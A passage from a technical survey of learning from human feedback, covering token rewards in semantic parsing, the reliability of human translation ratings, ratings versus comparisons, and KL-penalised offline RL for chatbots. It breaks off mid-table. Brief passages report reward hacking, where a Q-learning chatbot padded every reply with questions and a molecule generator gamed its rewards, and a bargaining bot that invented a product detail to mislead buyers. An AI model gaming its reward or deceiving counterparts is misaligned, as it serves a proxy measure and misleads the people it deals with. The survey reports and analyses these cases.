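J_T = (1/n) Σ Σ rₜⱼ · log π(yₜⱼ | xₜ, yₜ₁, …, yₜ,ⱼ₋₁), where the inner sum runs over the tokens j of each query.

The workshop version, *Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing* (2018), explains that taking logarithms makes it possible to reward each token separately. Only the approved tokens count, as with error markings in translation, so the parser can still learn from the rest of a query that has one wrong label.

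The network had first learned from 2,000 questions paired with correct queries. Lawrence and Riezler measured its performance by F1, which combines the share of all questions it answers correctly with the share of its returned answers that are correct. It started at 57.45%. They also repeated the experiment on 22,765 queries, simulating the feedback by comparing each query with the correct one. The table shows the gain in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

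| Training method | 995 queries, human feedback | 22,765 queries, simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate fully correct queries only | +0.34 | +5.77 |
| Whole-query rewards, plain objective | +0.59 | +4.35 |
| Whole-query rewards, one-step-late | +0.56 | +5.46 |
| Token rewards | +0.66 | +6.40 |
| Token rewards, one-step-late | +0.99 | +6.96 |

Lawrence and Riezler put the largest gain at 7.45% in their introduction, but their results show a rise from 57.45% to 64.41%, or 6.96 points.

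With human feedback, the best method gained about one point and did significantly better than both the original system and imitating only the fully correct queries. The advantage of token rewards over whole-query rewards was too small to be statistically significant, but it was significant on the simulated log, which had about 23 times as much feedback and no human error. The simulation probably overstates what the same amount of human feedback would achieve, but nobody collected enough to test this.

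On the larger log, imitating only the fully correct queries worked better than either method that used whole-query rewards. A whole-query reward is either 0 or 1, and the objective ignores outputs with a reward of 0, so imitation and the whole-query methods learn from the same correct queries. Only the token rewards added information that imitation had discarded.

The one-step-late denominator helped on the simulated log only when the researchers kept updating it. Calculating it once at the start gave 63.82%, compared with 63.85% without it, which is expected because a constant denominator only rescales the steps. Updating it four times in each pass through the data gave 64.41%. As training makes the logged queries more probable, the denominator grows and the steps shrink, so the method may have worked partly by gradually lowering the learning rate.

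About 90% of the answers that human feedback corrected had involved a wrong map label. For "closest Florist from Manchester in walking distance", the original network searched for places labelled "landuse: retail", while the retrained one correctly used "shop: florist". The feedback never included the correct label, so the network must have drawn on other queries in which it had already used that label correctly. Lawrence and colleagues had described this effect, called implicit exploration, in translation. It cannot help with a label that the network has never produced or seen.

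### Obstacles to learning from real logs

In their 2020 survey, Kreutzer and colleagues tried to explain why companies still used such logs mainly to evaluate their systems and seldom to train them. Part of the reason is the lack of exploration. They mention methods from robotics and control that explore only within safe limits, but nobody had yet adapted these to language. Value-based offline methods, which researchers had begun to try on open-ended chat, also depend on how varied the log is.

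The other obstacles concern the feedback. A company does not want to interrupt users to ask for ratings, but it can watch what they do. If a user edits a translation, that suggests a fault, and if they copy or share it unchanged, it was probably good enough. But people disagree about quality even when they give explicit ratings, and the feedback on one e-commerce site's translations was too noisy to learn from. Kreutzer and colleagues expected feedback on dialogue to be even noisier.

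Standard advice from reinforcement learning did not help much. Two common suggestions, starting from a policy that already works and inferring the reward from examples of good behaviour, both need the expert-made data that learning from users was supposed to replace. Researchers also recommended particular kinds of feedback, especially comparisons between two outputs, without checking how reliably people could give them. Kreutzer and colleagues argued that the design of the rating interface should be studied in its own right, since it determines the reward the system learns from.

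Kreutzer and colleagues' main proposal was to first train a reward model on the human feedback, which they considered the simpler task, and then use it to rate as many new outputs as the policy needs. This lets the policy explore without showing users bad outputs. In simulations they cite, the doubly robust objective closed much of the gap between offline and online learning even with an imperfect reward model. A separate reward model might also average out some of the noise in individual ratings, or it might introduce biases of its own, but they noted that nobody had yet measured either effect.

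## How reliable human ratings are as a training signal: translation studies of 2017–2018

Most of these translation experiments used perfectly consistent simulated raters. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) also simulated the ratings but distorted them in three ways to make them more like human ratings.

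### Adding human-like noise

Their systems translated TED talks from German and Chinese into English. The training algorithm resembled REINFORCE, with a second network that predicted the final score from the words translated so far and supplied the baseline. Each translation earned its BLEU score s, on a scale from 0 to 1, after one of these distortions:

- Coarse ratings: rounding s to the nearest of g + 1 evenly spaced levels, as star ratings do.
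- Variable ratings: adding a random error to s. Its size came from 7,200 translations that several Mechanical Turk workers had each rated out of 100. People agreed fairly well about very good and very bad translations, but one with an average of 50 could easily get anything from 20 to 80.
- Skewed ratings: replacing s with s^ρ. A harsh rater has a ρ above 1, and a generous one has a ρ below 1. With ρ = 4, a score of 0.3 shrinks to 0.008.

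With undistorted scores, one pass through the training sentences raised the average BLEU score of the translations produced during that pass by 2.8 points for German and 1.1 for Chinese. The table shows how much of this gain remained with distorted scores.

| Ratings | Effect on the gain |
|---|---|
| Six or more levels | None |
| Two levels, good or bad | Smaller, but still at least one point |
| Random error with a fifth of the human variance | None |
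| Random error with the full human variance | About 30% smaller |
| Moderately harsh or generous | At most 10% smaller |
| Extremely harsh (ρ = 4) | Up to 35% smaller |

The system therefore still learned fairly well under realistic noise, keeping about 70% of the gain, though Kreutzer and colleagues cite this experiment in their 2020 survey as showing how badly translation systems handle human-level noise. The simulation also made learning easier because its random errors averaged out to the true score, so they cancelled over many sentences. As Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, real raters' errors probably also depend on the sentence.

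### Star ratings at eBay

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used ratings from customers of the online marketplace eBay. Its Spanish site showed machine translations of English product titles. Customers who moved the mouse over a title saw the original and could give the translation one to five stars. The log contained about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. A third of the titles had more than one rating, and the researchers averaged these. More than half of all titles had five stars.

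Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of these titles again, and their agreement with each other was only κ = 0.12. This version of κ, the chance-corrected measure that PARADISE had applied to task success, treats four stars against five as a complete disagreement, so it somewhat understates the raters' consistency. The annotators' average ratings were essentially unrelated to the customers' ratings, with a correlation of −0.05.

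Three other annotators reviewed 2,000 customer ratings and agreed with 42.3% of them, mostly the high ones. Customers gave one star to one title for bean seeds that the first annotators rated 4.66. eBay had not told customers what the stars meant, whereas the annotators worked from written criteria. Some customers may have been rating the photograph, the product or the seller.

The researchers then tried to improve a translation system that had not been trained on product titles. They used the stars as rewards in a counterfactual objective like that of Lawrence and colleagues, then repeated the training with the stars randomly shuffled among the titles. They also trained the system without the stars, rewarding it for reproducing the logged translations or producing something similar.

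| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Original system | 28.38 |
| Stars as rewards | 28.19 |
| Shuffled stars as rewards | 28.19 |
| All logged translations as examples | 34.47 |
| Only translations with five stars | 34.35 |
| Random selection of about the same size | 34.16 |

Training with customers' real star ratings worked no better than training with shuffled ones. The logged translations raised the score by six points, but selecting only those with five stars made no significant difference. The new system evidently learned to translate product titles by copying eBay's existing system.

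Training a reward model on customers' star ratings did not make the ratings a useful training signal. On titles held out from training, the model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with customers' ratings, compared with 0.88 for a similar model trained to predict simulated ratings. A policy trained using the reward model received higher predicted rewards than the original system, but its BLEU score hardly changed, at 28.41, and its translations needed more editing to match the references. The reward model had greatly overrated translations with serious faults.

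The learning method was probably not the problem. When Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the stars with BLEU scores, training with the same counterfactual objective gained 1.81 points, and shuffling the scores removed the gain. The comparison is inexact because the simulated ratings applied to the original system's own translations, while the stars applied to those of eBay's production system.

### Rewards from searches and clicks

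eBay also had feedback that customers gave without meaning to. When someone searches in Spanish, the site translates the query into English, finds matching products and translates their titles back into Spanish. A click on a title suggests that the customer found what they wanted, and the query shows which words they would have used for it. The researchers kept 164,065 clicks, 15% of the original collection, after discarding cases where the query was the same in both languages or hardly matched the product.

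One customer searched for "candado bicicleta", a bicycle lock, and clicked on a title that used "cerradura", another Spanish word for a lock. Query recall, the share of the query's words that appear in the translated title, was 50%. During training, each word in a translation received a reward of 1 if it matched a word in the query, allowing for small differences in spelling, and 0 otherwise. A system trained only on this reward would learn to repeat the query and leave out everything else, so the researchers also trained it to imitate the logged titles.

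Query recall rose from 45.96% to 68.12%. Imitating all the logged titles had already raised it to 63.21%, so the word rewards added about five points. They barely affected overall translation quality, which went from 34.39 to 34.52 BLEU. The system learned some better word choices, such as "taladro" for a drill, but it also translated "foundation", the make-up, as "fundación", which means a charitable foundation.

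Users chose the words in these queries for their own purposes, as they did when rephrasing requests to Alexa. A query can therefore show which word in a title to change, whereas a low star rating might not be about the translation.

### Measuring agreement among raters

The eBay results did not show whether the customers, the interface or the five-star scale had made the ratings so poor. Kreutzer and colleagues studied the scale in a more controlled setting, with the students who had struggled to weigh one type of translation error against another. Sixteen students rated 800 English translations of German sentences from TED talks on a five-point scale. Fourteen compared the same translations in 400 pairs, with the option of stating no preference. A quarter of the material appeared twice, to test whether each rater was consistent.

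The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same translation, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the data. On a numerical scale, disagreement is the squared difference between the ratings, so a difference between four and five stars counts much less than one between one and five. Alpha is 1 when ratings agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance.

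Suppose one person gives three translations 5, 4 and 3 stars, and a stricter person gives them 3, 2 and 1. They differ by two stars every time, so D_o is 4. The average squared difference across all pairs of the six ratings is also 4, so alpha is 0, even though both people rank the translations in the same order. Normalising each rater's scores, as PARADISE did with its measures, raises alpha to 1. Comparisons cannot be corrected this way because they do not use a scale.

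| Measure of agreement (alpha) | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters, original data | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After normalising | 0.28 | – |
| After normalising, most self-consistent raters only | 0.51 (8 raters) | 0.39 (5 raters) |
| After normalising, most disputed translations removed | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Of raters with themselves on repeated items | 0.40 | 0.51 |

In the original data, agreement between raters was almost the same for ratings and comparisons. The 2020 survey quotes agreement of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, and concludes that the usual belief that comparisons are more reliable is false for translation. Those figures were calculated after normalising the scores and then keeping only half of the students who gave ratings and about a third of those who made comparisons. The survey also says the 0.39 came from removing disputed translations,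 but the original study obtained it by removing raters.

### Two kinds of reward model

Kreutzer and colleagues trained a reward model r̂ on each type of feedback. For the five-point ratings, they normalised the scores, averaged them for each translation and minimised the squared error:

L = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − r̂(yᵢ))²

For the comparisons they used the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the rewards of two translations into the probability that a person prefers the first:

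P(y¹ ≻ y²) = exp r̂(y¹) / [exp r̂(y¹) + exp r̂(y²)]

L = −(1/n) Σ [q₁ log P(y¹ ≻ y²) + q₂ log P(y² ≻ y¹)]

Here q₁ and q₂ are the shares of raters who preferred each translation. If the rewards are 1 and 0, the model predicts that 73% of people will choose the first. If 90% actually do, training widens the gap between the rewards towards 2.2. The prediction depends only on this gap, so two excellent translations can produce the same data as two terrible ones.

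The human ratings alone were too few to train a neural network, so about 80% of the training batches came from 90,000 translations of other texts with simulated scores. The translation system then produced five translations of each sentence, and the reward model scored them. The researchers kept these translations close to the system's most probable output because the reward model might misjudge unusual ones. The table shows BLEU on test sentences.

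| Source of reward | Simulated ratings | Students' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None (original system) | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Logged ratings, used directly | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on five-point ratings | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| Unlimited simulated scores, no reward model | 32.5 | – |

The students' ratings of 800 translations produced a modest gain of 1.1 points, compared with the 5.5 points available from unlimited clean scores. Most of that gain depended on having a reward model. The size of the students' contribution is uncertain because the study did not report results for a reward model trained only on the 90,000 simulated scores.

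Five-point ratings gave a significantly better system than comparisons, but the gap was just as large with simulated feedback, so human unreliability cannot explain it. Part of the cause may be how the researchers simulated comparisons. They put BLEU scores between 0 and 1 into the Bradley-Terry formula, so a translation that scored 20 BLEU points higher than its rival won only 55% of the time, and the comparisons gave little information about which translation was better.

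Averaging probably explains why the students' ratings were useful when eBay's were not. If k raters with agreement α score each translation, the reliability of their average is roughly

kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula from the theory of mental tests. If all 16 students rated every translation, their average rating had a reliability of about 0.86. The average of the eight most consistent students would have reached only 0.89, and training on their ratings alone again gave 28.1 BLEU. At eBay, about two thirds of the titles had only one rating, but more ratings per title would not have helped if customers were judging something other than the translation.

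### Do scales beat comparisons?

Kreutzer and colleagues concluded that five-point ratings were about as reliable as comparisons and easier to learn from. Their data support the claim of similar reliability well, but do not show that five-point ratings are more reliable. With so few raters, the only significant difference in agreement was between five-point ratings before and after normalising. The students who made comparisons were more consistent with themselves, but that could easily have been chance (p = 0.16). Comparisons were also slightly more reliable when the researchers removed disputed translations instead of inconsistent raters.

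A larger study suggests that professional translators evidently do not agree much better than students do. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three professionals judge each translation in three ways. When they marked the errors in one translation at a time, alpha was 0.22 for Chinese–English and 0.23 for English–German. Choosing the better of two translations gave 0.24 for both language pairs, and marking errors in two translations side by side gave 0.25 and 0.36. The translations came from systems of similar quality, which makes agreement difficult.

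Seeing two translations together mainly helped annotators be consistent. When both Chinese–English translations contained the same error, annotators marked it the same way 67% of the time if they saw the translations side by side, compared with 24% if they saw them separately. Choosing between two translations cost about a third less than marking errors, but annotators had to weigh accuracy against style in their heads.

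Comparisons have a clearer advantage for images. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judging image captions agreed more often when they compared than when they gave scores. Comparisons also produced more similar rankings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements. The experts used the rating scale differently, with the share of extreme scores ranging from 10% to 81%. Normalising can correct some of this, so a fair test should set normalised ratings against comparisons, as the translation study did.

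### Ratings and comparisons of language models' answers

Developers of RLHF adopted comparisons as their main form of feedback. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) examined how much that choice matters for chatbots by collecting ratings and comparisons of the same answers. Annotators rated two answers on a five-point scale, then said which was better and by how much. The researchers trained reward models on each kind of data and tested how often the models picked the better answer on the RewardBench benchmark.

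| Training data and method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ratings, squared error | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Comparisons weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

Ratings again beat ordinary comparisons, but most of the difference disappeared when a "much better" counted three times as much as a "slightly better". The two kinds of data also complemented each other, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. However, the same people rated the answers and then compared them in one sitting, so the rating may have made their comparisons more careful.

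Filtering affects agreement in these data even more than it did in the students' ratings. Agreement about the direction and strength of preferences was initially 0.49, on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more. It rose to 0.88 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the pairs that still divided annotators. Dropping those pairs makes the training data cleaner, but it also removes the cases on which people really differ. According to *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), reward models' scores match human judgements much less closely where annotators disagree, for both ratings and comparisons.

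Recent studies without this kind of filtering usually find moderate agreement. Five annotators comparing chatbots' answers in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had an alpha of 0.47, after the researchers left out a sixth who agreed less with the rest. In 63% of their disagreements, one person saw a tie and the other preferred an answer. Comparisons of dementia-care conversations in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) gave an alpha of 0.59. But rating scales don't always produce low agreement. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings of 300 responses had an average correlation of 0.967.

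People also change their minds, especially about small differences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68% of them. They did so in 73.9% of the comparisons where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better". Strength of preference is therefore useful partly because it indicates which judgements are likely to last.

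The strength of a preference would also matter if everyone agreed on which answer was better, because comparisons don't record it. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no method can always find the best model from comparisons alone. Suppose model A gives safer medical advice and model B writes a better poem. Two developers agree on which answer is better in each case, but one cares more about the advice and the other more about the poem. Their comparisons are identical, so a training method that uses only comparisons must choose the same model for both, and it will be the wrong one for one of them. The Bradley-Terry model cannot recover the strength of a preference from how often people choose each answer, because nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, just as they will prefer one without dangerous advice.

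Star ratings do not solve this problem either, because five stars are not worth exactly five times as much as one. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. They collected over 25,000 such judgements, which took about 6–10% longer each than plain comparisons. In a small test, labellers chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts selected the model they preferred 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on comparisons.

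The benefit was smaller in full training. Models trained on the amounts favoured the preferred answer about as often as models trained on plain comparisons (51.6% versus 51.1% of cases). Weighting each case by the amount people said they would pay raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. Nobody paid anything, so the amounts may overstate or understate how much people cared.

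## Offline reinforcement learning for open-ended chat since 2019

The raters in these studies judged one answer at a time. In casual conversation, the effect of a remark may only show in what the other person says next, or several turns later. Value-based methods can in principle account for such delayed effects. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried them on recorded chat in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), as did Jaques, Shen and colleagues in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020). With Tay in mind, the researchers wanted to train and test their bots before releasing them to the public.

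### Why Q-learning fails on a fixed record

Q-learning uses nearly the same equation as the telephone systems of the 1990s:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here the action a is a single word, and the state s is the conversation so far, including any words already written in the reply. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After the last word of a reply, the next state s′ includes the person's response, so the value of a reply can reflect what it leads to. Training adjusts a neural network until the two sides of the equation roughly agree.

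Taking the maximum overestimates values because it tends to pick words whose estimates are too high. If every word is really worth 0 and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of eight estimates will average 1.4, and the highest of 20,000 will average about 4. A typical video game offers the player about eight actions, but the chatbots had a vocabulary of 20,000 words. The equation also passes each error back to the previous word, where the next maximum adds to it. If new errors of this size arise at every step, the values end up about 4 too high with a discount of 0.5, and 36 too high with a discount of 0.9.

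A chatbot that learns from a fixed record cannot try an overrated action and correct its estimate. Henderson and colleagues' flight-booking system, which had only 74 actions, had the same limitation. In live training, optimistic estimates encourage the bot to explore. Offline, they make it favour the words with the least data in the record, because the estimates for those words are the noisiest.

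### A penalty borrowed from music

The most important remedy came from earlier work on melodies. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. The network learned much about real music, but 63% of its notes were in passages that repeated the same note excessively. The researchers wrote rewards based on a composition textbook, such as a penalty of 100 for each excessive repetition. These rules left out most of what makes a melody pleasant, so a network that followed only the rules would have lost what it had learned from the songs.

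They therefore kept a frozen copy of the original network, p, and trained a new policy π to maximise

J = E[r] / c − KL(π, p), where KL(π, p) = Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / p(y)]

E[r] is the expected reward. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and grows when π often produces outputs that are unlikely under p. A larger c keeps the new policy closer to the original and gives the reward less influence.

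Excessive repetition almost disappeared, and listeners on Mechanical Turk clearly preferred the new melodies. A network trained only on the rules chose notes that the original network typically gave a probability of 0.026, the same as random choice among the 38 possible actions.

The penalty did not make up for a poor reward. In a second experiment, the network wrote chemical formulas as strings of letters and earned rewards for valid, drug-like molecules that would be easy to make. A model could exploit these rewards by writing just "N" or an endless chain of carbon atoms, so the researchers had to add rules against both. The final version produced slightly more valid molecules, 36% compared with 30%, but their average drug-likeness score fell from 0.68 to 0.42.

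### The best policy under the penalty

The objective has an exact solution, which is easiest to see when each whole reply y counts as one action. The probabilities must sum to 1, a condition that a Lagrange multiplier λ enforces. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y)/c − log [π(y) / p(y)] − 1 − λ = 0

and therefore

π(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/c) · exp(−1 − λ)

The last factor is the same for every reply, so its only job is to make the probabilities sum to 1. The optimum is

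π\*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/c) / Z, with Z = Σ p(y) · exp(r(y)/c)

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same derivation for current language models, where the reward may come from human preferences or an automatic check of the answer.

Suppose a bot has three possible replies, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3.

| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 3) | Average reward |
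|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| c = 2 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| c = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.74 |

At c = 2, the factors exp(r/c) are 1, 1.65 and 4.48. Reply C becomes more than three times as likely, but A remains the most common. At c = 0.5, the factors are 1, 7.39 and 403, and C becomes the most common.

The same formula shows why the penalty helps with overestimated values. If the original model produces a nonsensical fourth reply once in a million times, and its value is wrongly estimated at 5, plain Q-learning would choose it every time. With the penalty, its probability rises only to about one in 110,000 at c = 2, because exp(5/2) is only about 12, and to about one in 1,000 at c = 0.5.

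Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, in which p is the prior belief and exp(r/c) is the evidence. They show that the objective equals log Z − KL(π, π\*) up to a constant factor, so any policy other than π\* scores lower. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the replies with the highest reward. They argue that this would be undesirable even with a perfect reward, because a language model should be able to produce more than one sentence. The penalty later became a standard part of RLHF.

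### Softer maximums and pessimistic estimates

Jaques and colleagues added two further protections for chat. One replaces the maximum in the Q-learning equation with a soft maximum:

log Σ p(a′ | s′) · exp Q(s′, a′), with Q now in units of c

This soft maximum is log Z from the formula above, applied to the next word, and it gives little weight to words to which the language model assigns low probability. In the three-reply example at c = 2, the ordinary maximum is 3/2 = 1.5 and the soft maximum is 0.29. If the value of reply C were overestimated at 5, the ordinary maximum would rise by 1 and the soft maximum by only 0.25.

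The other protection uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network each time it makes a prediction. The researchers ran the network five times and kept the lowest estimate. For a word that occurs often in the record, the five estimates might be 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1, so the bot would use 0.9. A word with hardly any data might get −1.0, 0.2, 1.5, 2.4 and 3.0. Although its average is higher, the bot would avoid it because its lowest estimate is −1.0.

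They adapted batch-constrained Q-learning as a rival method. Fujimoto and colleagues had developed it for continuous actions such as a robot's movements. In the chat version, the language model proposes several likely words and the bot picks the one with the highest Q value. The language model limits which words the bot can choose but does not otherwise affect their Q values.

### Rewards from laughter, sentiment and questions

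The researchers trained more than 40 bots on film dialogue and Reddit conversations, and put them on a website where people could chat with them. The 2019 study used 14,232 exchanges, each consisting of a user's message and the bot's reply. By 2020 the researchers had 46,061 exchanges, and kept 45,179 after removing profanities, one-character messages and invalid input. Users could vote individual replies up or down, but the researchers computed most of the rewards afterwards from the text of the conversations.

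A model trained to predict emojis in tweets estimated the sentiment of each message. Other programs counted laughter such as "haha" and measured how similar the bot's reply was to the user's message. The bot also earned half a point for a question word and another half for a question mark. In 2019 the total reward included the length of the conversation and the number of words the user typed. For the 2020 study the researchers considered 30 signals and kept those that matched users' votes, such as laughter, which was more frequent after replies that users had voted up. They dropped conversation length because it did not match the votes, and added a reward for not repeating words.

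Both studies used a discount factor of 0.5. In their equations it applies at every word, so a reward ten words later counts for about a thousandth of its value. The bots could therefore learn little about the effects of a reply several turns later, although learning these effects was a main reason for using Q-learning.

New users then talked to the trained bots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for a total between 5 and 35. In 2019, 90 people gave 718 ratings after at least three turns with each bot. In 2020, 80 people gave 600 ratings after at least six turns.

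The bot trained by plain Q-learning earned reward in the easiest way, by asking a question in every reply and filling each reply to the 30-word limit with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" When a user thanked it, it replied with more questions. This part of the reward depended only on the bot's own words, so the bot could earn it without pleasing users. The bots trained with a KL penalty used more plausible language and became cheerful and polite, wishing users a great day. Other reward-trained models, including current ones, have learned similar shortcuts.

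### Better than other methods, worse than no training

The table gives the total ratings. The 2019 bots started from a somewhat larger language model with extra training on sentiment and meaning, so the two columns are not directly comparable. The 95% margins of error range from about 1 to 2 points.

| Bot | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| KL penalty, ordinary Q-learning | 13.98 | 12.18 |
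| KL penalty, soft maximum | 14.67 | 11.30 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 10.58 | 10.17 |
| Plain Q-learning, lowest of five estimates | 11.07 | 9.38 |
| Plain Q-learning | 11.91 | 8.70 |

The KL penalty made a significant difference in both studies. The other protections had much smaller effects, all within the margin of error. Taking the lowest of five estimates raised the total in 2020 but lowered it in 2019, and the soft maximum helped only in 2019.

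All the trained bots scored well below the language model they started from. The 2019 study mentions only in a footnote that training had not improved the quality ratings, and it does not give the original model's score. That score, 18.59, appears in an appendix to the 2020 study, next to the results of the 2019 bots.

A very strong KL penalty would leave the original model, which people rated highest, unchanged. The penalised bots may therefore have beaten the other bots by staying closer to that model, without learning anything useful from the feedback.

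Users responded more positively to the 2020 bots trained with a KL penalty, which scored 0.10 with ordinary Q-learning and 0.25 with the soft maximum on a combined, standardised measure of users' reactions, compared with −0.04 for the original model. Training improved the measure it optimised, but people's opinion of the conversations fell. The largest drop was in diversity, where the best of the trained bots scored 2.65 and the original scored 4.05. Jaques and colleagues suggest that the small dataset led the bots to repeat a narrow range of remarks that had earned high rewards. They also concede that their rewards do not capture everything that makes a conversation good.

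### Implicit signals and votes

Both studies conclude that implicit signals are a better source of reward than votes, because few people vote. To test this, the researchers trained bots on one signal each, all with the KL penalty, the soft maximum and the pessimistic estimates. The table shows the bots' total ratings with 95% margins.

| Only source of reward | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Users' votes | 13.00 ± 1.65 | 14.53 ± 1.96 |
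| Users' sentiment | 15.40 ± 1.49 | 14.40 ± 2.25 |
| Users' laughter | 12.98 ± 1.60 | 14.28 ± 1.96 |
| Questions by the bot | 14.71 ± 1.63 | 14.05 ± 2.14 |
| Little repetition by the bot | – | 15.48 ± 1.97 |

In 2019 the bot trained on sentiment beat the one trained on votes by 2.4 points, while the bot trained on laughter did no better than the one trained on votes. The 2.4-point gap would be barely significant if the researchers had planned only that comparison, but sentiment was the best of seven implicit signals, so it will look good partly by luck.

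The advantage of sentiment did not recur in 2020, when the bot trained on votes scored 0.13 points higher than the one trained on sentiment. The caption of the 2020 results nevertheless states that implicit signals outperform votes. The sentiment bot was ahead in one category, "quality", by 2.60 to 2.53, which is well within the margin of error. The bot trained not to repeat itself had the highest total, but its training signal came entirely from its own words, not from user feedback.

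Votes also contributed to the success of the other signals in 2020, because the researchers had used votes to decide which signals to keep. Scarce rewards may have accidentally helped a bot by keeping it close to the original language model, which people liked better than any of the trained bots. The two studies therefore support the claim that votes are rare, but they do not settle which kind of feedback teaches a bot more.

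### Bargaining on Craigslist

Two years later, a bot trained offline did beat its own language model in people's ratings. *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) trained the bot to sell goods listed on Craigslist, the classified advertisements site. It used 6,682 advertisements, over which pairs of people on Mechanical Turk had negotiated as buyer and seller. The reward was 10 times the ratio of the sale price to the asking price, or −20 if one side rejected the final offer. This reward measures what a seller wants much more directly than laughter measures the quality of a chat.

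CHAI generated its replies with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the bargaining dialogues. At each turn, GPT-2 proposed five replies and the program drew five possible prices. A Q-function trained on the recorded dialogues scored the 25 combinations, and the bot picked one at random, favouring high scores. Training also took the maximum Q-value only over replies that GPT-2 had proposed. This keeps out gibberish and reduces the overestimation, because the highest of five noisy values is too high by only about 1.2 standard deviations.

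The researchers tested three versions, one with just this restriction and two with further penalties on unfamiliar actions, against five simulated buyers.

| Seller | Deals accepted | Average revenue, as a share of the asking price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 32.9% | 0.21 |
| CHAI, candidate replies only | 81.9% | 0.65 |
| CHAI, lower values for unseen actions | 88.7% | 0.67 |
| CHAI, prices kept near recorded ones | 79.8% | 0.65 |
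| Best earlier system, with hand-designed dialogue acts | 80.4% | 0.66 |

The extra penalties made little difference. Most of the benefit came from generating replies with a language model and choosing among them with a value function.

Sixteen people then bargained twice with each of three systems: the simplest version of CHAI, GPT-2 alone and an earlier system. They rated fluency, coherence, relevance and human-likeness from 1 to 5. CHAI scored 15.84 out of 20, GPT-2 alone 12.84 and the earlier system 11.25. GPT-2 was almost as fluent as CHAI but handled prices poorly. When a buyer offered $3,000 for a flat listed at $3,395, it countered with $2,200.

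CHAI could mislead buyers when it acted as the seller. For example, it told one buyer that it had used a phone for "just a month", a detail that was not in the advertisement. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the reward did not encourage truthfulness.

### Learning values without searching for the maximum

CHAI had to generate candidate replies during training, which is slow. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, found a way to train only on words that occur in the record. Their method, ILQL, estimates the value V of a state by minimising an asymmetric squared error:

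L = |τ − 1[u < 0]| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The term 1[u < 0] equals 1 when Q is below V and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, all errors count equally, and V becomes the average value of the recorded actions. With τ = 0.9, errors where V is too low count nine times as much as errors where it is too high, which pushes V towards the value of the best recorded actions.

Suppose the three replies from the earlier example occur in the record 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, with values of 0, 1 and 3. V is then 0.40 at τ = 0.5, 1.14 at τ = 0.9 and 2.56 at τ = 0.99. As τ increases, V approaches the maximum of 3 without the algorithm having to evaluate any reply outside the record.

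The bot chooses its words by

π(a | s) ∝ p(a | s) · exp[β · (Q(s, a) − V(s))]

This is again the optimum under a KL penalty, with β in place of 1/c and the learned advantage of each word in place of the reward. Because the language model and the values remain separate, a developer can change β without retraining. The researchers also lowered the values of words that did not occur in the data, since p can give small probabilities to very strange words.

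ILQL was tested on a game in which the bot asks questions about a hidden picture and another model answers them. The bot lost a point for every turn in which a program could not identify the picture from the dialogue. In a harder version, it also lost two points whenever the answer was "yes" or "no", although the recorded dialogues were full of such answers. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Method | Original reward | With the yes-or-no penalty |
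|---|---|---|
| Imitate all dialogues | −5.25 | −10.85 |
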